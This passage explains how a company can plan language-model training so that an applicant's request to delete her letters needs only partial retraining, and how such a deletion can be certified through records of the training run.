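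The company can reduce the retraining that deletion requests require by planning for them. It can group each person's letters together, leave the data most likely to be withdrawn until the end of training, or divide the applicants among separate adapters. If an applicant's letters all lie in the last tenth of the run, replaying the run from just before them repeats only about a tenth of the training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise suggests organising storage and training so that deletion is verifiable from the start, since it is hard to certify unlearning in a model whose training was opaque.

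The certificate would not cover a copy of her letter that she had posted online and that was in the pretraining data. She also could not verify the deletion from the weights alone, because a different training history could in principle produce the same weights. She or an auditor would have to check the company's records of the run: the starting checkpoint, the list of deleted letters and the plan for the replay.
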